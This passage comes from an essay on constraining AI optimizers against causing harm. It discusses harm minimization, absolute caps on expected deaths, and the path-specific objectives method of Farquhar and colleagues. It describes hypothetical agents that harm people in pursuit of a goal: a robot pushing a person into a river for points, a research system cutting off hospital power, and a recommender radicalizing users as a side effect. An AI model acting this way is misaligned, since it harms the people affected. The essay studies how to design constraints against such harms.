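The minimization requirement is the natural answer to rerouting. In the mining example, sealing in the waste gives up eight points of benefit and prevents 20 illnesses, so Walzer's version would probably require it. A system that can search thousands of plans is also better able to find less harmful ones, so programmers should hold it to a stricter standard.

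Minimization works less well when the goal is extremely valuable. Suppose waiting for a separate power supply would reduce the research system's expected benefit by 1%, or 10,000 of a million lives saved. That is twice as many as would die in the hospitals, so the system will not wait unless it gives extra weight to the deaths it causes.

An absolute cap avoids this comparison. A system that may never cause more than 100 expected deaths can't cut off the hospitals, however valuable its research is. If the cap applies to everything the system does over a long period, it also limits harms that add up.

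D'Alessandro explains why such prohibitions are hard to design. Almost every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so a ban on any such risk would leave the system unable to act. Any probability threshold that programmers set for acceptable risk will be arbitrary. The system also needs a way to choose when every option breaks the rule, because causing a thousand deaths is far better than causing human extinction.

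Programmers can partly solve that last problem by having the system choose the least harmful option when none satisfies the cap. Risk is harder to deal with. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 50,000 people amounts to 50 expected deaths, so it passes a cap of 100. Programmers would need a separate limit on the chance of a catastrophe.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a more flexible approach, in which a learning agent can treat safety constraints as high-priority moral reasons but can also learn that more important reasons override some of them. This could help an agent that must choose between two harms. However, the constraints are not absolute caps, so their protection depends on which reasons the agent has learned to rank above them.

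### Penalties and path-specific objectives

Another repair changes what the system gets points for. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) illustrates the problem with a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The robot earns one point for taking the long way and ten for taking the short way, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary optimizer pushes the person into a river and takes the short way.

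A penalty of 11 points for the push would reduce that plan's total to −1, so the robot would go the long way. Researchers have also tried to stop agents from changing parts of their environment for any reason, including in two 2020 papers that Farquhar and colleagues contrast with their own method. A penalty on changes is stricter than the doctrine in that it covers side effects as well as means.

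But a finite penalty has the same weakness as a finite ratio. If the ice cream were worth 1,000 points, the robot would accept the penalty and push. Penalizing every change would also discourage helpful changes, such as pulling someone out of the river. And if the robot lost points whenever the person moved, even by his own choice, it might stop him from walking away.

Farquhar and colleagues instead try to remove the robot's reason to push. Their method is for things that people can easily manipulate but for which nobody can write a good penalty, such as a person's political beliefs. They call these parts of the environment "delicate". The method has three steps:

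1. The designers decide what is delicate. In the example, it is the person's position.
2. They choose a default for it, such as its present state or how it would develop if the agent followed a policy they trust.
3. They score each action in a simulation that holds the delicate part at its default, so the agent gets no credit for results it achieves by changing that part.

The robot now gets its score as if the person were still on the path. The robot gains nothing by pushing him, so it goes the long way. If he falls into the river by accident, it takes the short way, because the path really is clear. Nothing in its score makes it stop to help him.

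This is close to the rule that ignores every benefit of harming people, and it has the same gap. Suppose the robot could also squeeze past the person on a narrow ledge, knocking him into the river. It would earn ten points on the ledge whether or not he was there, so his fall would be a side effect. The path-specific score would still be ten, and the robot would choose the ledge.

Simply adding a penalty for his being in the river would not help, because the simulation keeps him on the path. The designers would have to calculate the penalty separately, based on what they expect to happen to him. They could then count the harm to him while ignoring the benefits of harming him.

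Farquhar and colleagues observed this gap in a simulated article recommender. Users became more interested in whatever topics they saw, so an ordinary recommender had an incentive to make their tastes more predictable. Path-specific training slowed the change in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but it did not stop the change. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat.

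The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that an agent is unlikely to damage it without trying. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Patients who depend on a hospital's electricity are not stable in this sense, because an agent could easily cut their power without trying to harm them. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, though proving it is an open problem.

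Designers must also know enough about causes to run the simulation. They must observe things as hard to measure as beliefs and decide, on ethical grounds, what counts as delicate. Even then, an agent pursuing its goal may cause a harm that it has no incentive to cause. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the articles that most interest a user also radicalize him. The recommender would show them because they interest him, and his radicalization would be a side effect.
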